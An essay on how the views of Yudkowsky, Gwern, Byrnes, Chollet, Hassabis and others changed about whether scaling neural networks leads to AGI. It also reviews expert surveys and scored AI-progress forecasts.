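Yudkowsky has one of the longest records of opinion on this question. On a mailing list in September 1998, Emmanuel Charpentier argued that artificial networks did so well for their simplicity that people could expect memory, analogy, imagination and intuition to emerge from them. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, replied that classical AI and connectionism were both "flat wrong" and that people would have to program thought by hand. For analogy he recommended Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter that builds analogies out of a few basic elements. He wanted a machine whose higher level could direct fast, simple algorithms, as a person uses a pocket calculator.

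In a 2008 blog post about the choice between logical and connectionist AI, he argued that thousands of failures with one method are not evidence for another, because there are far more than two methods. He was replying to an argument he kept hearing, that logic had failed for decades, so intelligence must not be logical, so networks were the answer. A computer stops working when someone pulls out the power cord, but that is no reason to replace the processor. He added that networks had also failed to produce real AI for 30 years, and he didn't think that proved anything either.

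Yudkowsky thought the mathematics behind training a network was deeper than that behind a typical logic program. He also believed old-fashioned symbolic AI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon.

### What the 2008 post rejected

Readers still disagree about whether Yudkowsky was rejecting networks or only the arguments people made for them. The post praised a robot that learned to run in about a minute using a network of some 20 neurons, which its builders had copied from biology and understood every part of. Gwern, who had followed Yudkowsky's work for years, said Yudkowsky had never denied that networks could work. According to Gwern, his main objection was that nobody could see what a network was doing, which would make a powerful one extremely hard to make safe.

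Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) gives this reading some support. MIRI is the AI safety institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. One participant said the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and other narrow techniques, and that someone who cared about safety from the start would build something very different.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that Yudkowsky did expect little from networks. He cited a comment under the 2008 post in which Yudkowsky called himself "no fan of neurons", and another post that mocked people for offering networks as their brilliant new idea.

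Turner is probably right about what Yudkowsky expected, and the defenders are right about what the post argued. The post's reasoning holds regardless of how well networks turned out to work. Some of the other evidence is poor. One forum user remembered Yudkowsky saying around 2015 or 2016 that deep learning was not the royal road to AGI and that he leaned towards symbolic AI. In January 2026 the same user found the old comments and reported misremembering important details.

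Low expectations were normal at the time. Gwern already thought neural networks must be able to produce general intelligence, since brains are neural networks, but it seemed very far off. Even Schmidhuber, an energetic promoter of his laboratory's work, could show little more than wins in contests to recognise handwritten digits. Gwern said he and Yudkowsky had both been wrong about the timing. The one exception he named was Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. Legg based this partly on the growth of computing power and partly on discoveries in neuroscience, most of which Gwern thinks turned out not to matter.

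Another reader found this too pessimistic. In a 2007 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton had described a network that learned to compress unlabelled handwritten characters, and the reader thought this already showed some promise.

### From AlphaGo to "zero to two more breakthroughs"

In January 2016 Google announced that its Go program had beaten the European champion. According to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), experts had thought a computer was at least ten years from beating an elite professional. Yudkowsky wrote that month that he took the win as a sign that little time was left, though he hadn't seen Deep Blue's chess victory or driverless cars that way. He concluded that human intelligence was probably not that complicated and that current algorithms were touching its foundations, but not that deep learning would be the final algorithm. This was a large change from 2002, when he had mocked the hope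 that one simple principle would explain the mind.

During AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that one company with a big insight about architecture had jumped ahead of everyone else without needing components from rival Go programs. He also suggested that AlphaGo's apparent mistakes were moves too good for people to understand. After AlphaGo played some plainly bad moves and lost the fourth game, he added a note that the loss had undermined at least part of the article.

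Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* described AlphaGo differently, as a combination of old methods and superb engineering with no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs". So AlphaGo could serve as evidence either that AI advances through new ideas or that it advances by implementing old ones better.

AlphaGo Zero moved Yudkowsky further in October 2017. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he said that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains. He counted the result against Hanson, because the program played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. Hanson was not persuaded. He was asking whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world on tasks as broad as the whole economy, and he thought fast progress in a single game was weak evidence about that.

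Other researchers changed their views at about the same time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a decade earlier it had been far from obvious that known methods would work so well with faster computers and more data. He thought honesty now required him to take AI risk more seriously. Yudkowsky, who was also reacting to AI's progress at Go, had credited an insight, but Aaronson emphasised that the methods were already known.

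GPT-3 had less effect on Yudkowsky. In a written conversation in late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how strongly it counted against his views (Ngo and Yudkowsky 2021). Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had made something like an advance prediction. But he didn't believe that scaling the same design to 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had, would produce human-level performance. He said he had specific ideas about how to build AGI but kept them to himself because he thought publishing correct ones would be dangerous. He also acknowledged that between 2008 and 2015 he had made no notable predictions about which abilities would come before AGI.

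Ngo asked Yudkowsky to imagine a later GPT that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky replied that if the model was only repeating arguments from the internet, its debating skill would give it no ability to do science. By 2026 language models could both debate fluently and prove open conjectures. Developers had by then trained them extensively on problems with checkable answers, so this doesn't refute Yudkowsky outright, but little remains of the wide gap he expected between the two abilities.

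In 2023 Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 was in some ways a bit beyond where he had thought this approach would scale. In a TED talk that year (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*), he gave a "wild guess" that something smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". Zero would mean that nothing is missing, a possibility he would have dismissed in 1998. Results changed his mind more than arguments did, and he has acknowledged that deep learning advanced faster and earlier than in the view he had defended against Hanson. He still complains that nobody understands how these networks work.

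### Sutskever, Hassabis and Chollet

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved in the other direction. His image-recognition network AlexNet had shown in 2012 how much a large network could do. In remarks quoted in Transformer, he divided the field's recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Because systems had become so big, he said, it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He had changed his mind about where the next large gains would come from, but he wasn't saying that scaling had stopped working. Most leading researchers expect more data and computation to keep improving models in the near term.

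Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and he saw a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas were still missing. Six years earlier, Gwern had attributed to DeepMind the view that researchers must invent the parts of a mind one by one. If that was fair, Hassabis's estimate is a move towards scaling. It is also close to the guess of Yudkowsky, who wants laboratories like DeepMind to stop. Neither man said what counts as a big idea.

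Some researchers have only partly changed their views. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who is interested in how brains learn, told the site that people "did learn something from deep learning" and that language models can do a great deal when scaled up hugely. LeCun has not changed his view. Before leaving Meta in 2025, he said that scaling language models alone would not lead to human-level AI.

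In December 2024, Chollet accepted o3's score on his puzzles as a first sign of real adaptability, but a year later his organisation, ARC Prize, was still calling for new ideas. By the following July, commercial models had nearly solved the harder set of puzzles, sooner than that call had suggested. These models reasoned at length and checked their guesses, which GPT-3 could not do. Chollet was therefore right if he meant that larger pretraining runs would not be enough, but wrong if he meant that existing laboratories lacked the necessary ideas.

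### What coding agents changed for Byrnes

In an interview in early 2026, a podcaster who had just started using coding agents asked Byrnes whether they had changed his mind. Byrnes said that he had never held a strong view on how good language models would get at coding, but that if he had been forced to guess, he would have underestimated them. He also said that his earlier claim that language models would "plateau" was misleading, because a system can keep improving at some things, as chess programs still do at chess, and never become good at others.

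He kept his main claim, which is that language models can't keep building new concepts on top of other new concepts. He imagined millions of them sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to play in but no new training data. People in a similar position invented language, science and a global economy. He thought the models would not, because anything they discovered would stay in their limited context windows instead of their weights.

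He attributed their coding skill to the huge amount of code online and the billions of dollars companies spend on specialised data and training tasks. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it offline, a coding agent would use it worse than he did. He said he hadn't installed a coding agent himself and didn't know whether the remaining gaps would close soon.

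The mathematical results came later that year and persuaded the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who had doubted in 2025 that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote in August that they clearly could now, since they were solving important open problems. (He works with a company that sells AI forecasting, so he has a stake in the question.) The results are a weaker test of Byrnes's claim, because he had already allowed that a model might reach a new mathematical concept if people had done the preparatory work. He doubted only that it could then build on that concept for months. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a long chain of steps, each building on earlier ones, but a mathematician guided the work, and the results accumulated in proof files instead of the model's weights.

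### What surveys asked

A survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would lead to AGI. About three-quarters of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, said it was unlikely or very unlikely. The wording doesn't support the result's frequent use as a verdict against neural networks, because someone who expects networks to succeed after one more invention would also answer "unlikely". It is also unclear whether "current approaches" includes reinforcement learning or agents that run code.

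*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Todd contrasts this with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November, less than two years after the survey.

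Earlier experts did better, at least on average. In a survey about six years before ChatGPT, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later found their predictions "just right" on the broadest summary. An average can hide large errors, though. By then, AI was writing school essays but still couldn't fold laundry. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts.

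### Forecasts that someone scored

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer who had forecast fast progress, reviewed 18 months of AI predictions. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting political events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggested reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

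Some of the forecasts for the end of 2026 had already turned out to be wrong by the autumn. In the table, a model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
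| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He attributed part of his error to treating progress on a test as adding points, when early progress is closer to multiplying them. A score that starts at 2% and gains two points a year reaches 10% after four years, but one that doubles every year reaches 32%.

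Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. "Almost everyone" in Todd's title is also too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same group's forecasts were too low on computer use (60% against 72.6%) and on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, found overconfidence in both directions. He asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure of, and on one question the ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half of the readers could be right.

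None of this shows that scaling alone was enough. Most of the measures come from tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest. Todd's forecast relied on progress from pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation while a model is answering, and better software around the model. Someone could have predicted the scores perfectly while believing that bigger pretraining runs alone would have failed.

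### Advances once called necessary

Sceptics and optimists have both listed what AI still lacks. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum post, includes continual learning and hierarchical planning, the ability to break a task into smaller and smaller tasks. For example, making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. According to the post, AGI will take as long as it takes to solve each problem on the list. That assumes every item is necessary, and earlier claims about what AI needs have a mixed record.

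| Advance | Who asked for it, and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit symbols and variables | Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988; Marcus, 2003 | Added outside the network, when models write and run code. Whether networks need them inside is disputed. |
| A large hand-written store of knowledge | Lenat, 1995 | Found unnecessary. Pretraining on text supplied most of the knowledge. |
| Programming thought by hand | Yudkowsky, 1998 | Found unnecessary for what language models do now. |
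| World models learned from video | LeCun, 2022 | Disputed. Language models kept improving without them, but they help robots. |
| Planning at several levels | LeCun, 2022 | Disputed. Models carry out long tasks without a separate planner, but not always reliably. |
| Search through candidate programs | Chollet, 2025 | Added in a looser form. Models test written rules, and coding agents test code. |
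| Learning from the results of actions | Silver and Sutton, 2025 | Added where a program can check the result. Slow results in the real world are still rare as rewards. |
| Discernment that improves | Byrnes, 2025 | Disputed. Models make some good choices, but nobody has a good test of it. |
| Continual learning | Sutton, 2025; Dupoux and colleagues, 2026 | Disputed. Notes and frequent retraining do part of the job. |

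### Moved goalposts or renamed methods

Optimists often accuse sceptics of replacing each failed prediction with a harder demand, and some sceptics deserve the criticism. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Byrnes's position also became harder to refute when he retreated from "plateau", because almost no result could disprove the claim that models will always be worse along some dimension.

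But the accusation fits less well when the person accused had made the later demand from the start. Byrnes was asking for open-ended accumulation of knowledge in January 2025. Chollet's definition of intelligence also came before the scores that people use against him, and his team's newest games test exploration, which the grid puzzles never did. The two advances in the table that proved unnecessary are demands from the 1990s, and their supporters never replaced them with harder versions.

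Sceptics, in turn, accuse optimists of calling every new method "scaling" once it works. Gwern, in *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, credits deep learning's improvement almost entirely to hardware and to "making better use of hardware", a phrase that can cover nearly any improvement in an algorithm. But he has some good evidence. Several older papers had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but small refinements to conventional networks overtook them before there was enough data and computation to make it work.

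The accusation is fairer against the hypothesis as Gwern defended it in 2020, that researchers only had to train larger networks. On Chollet's first puzzles, larger pretraining runs achieved little until OpenAI also trained a model to reason at length. Describing that progress as scaling hides the importance of the extra training, although that training relied on reinforcement learning, which Christiano had already counted on in 2016.

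Todd's forecasts are hard to reinterpret later because each has a number and a date. Hassabis's even odds and Yudkowsky's "zero to two" are much easier to reinterpret. If a working method for continual learning appeared next year, one person could count it as the missing big idea, and another could call it the kind of innovation that scaling always needed.
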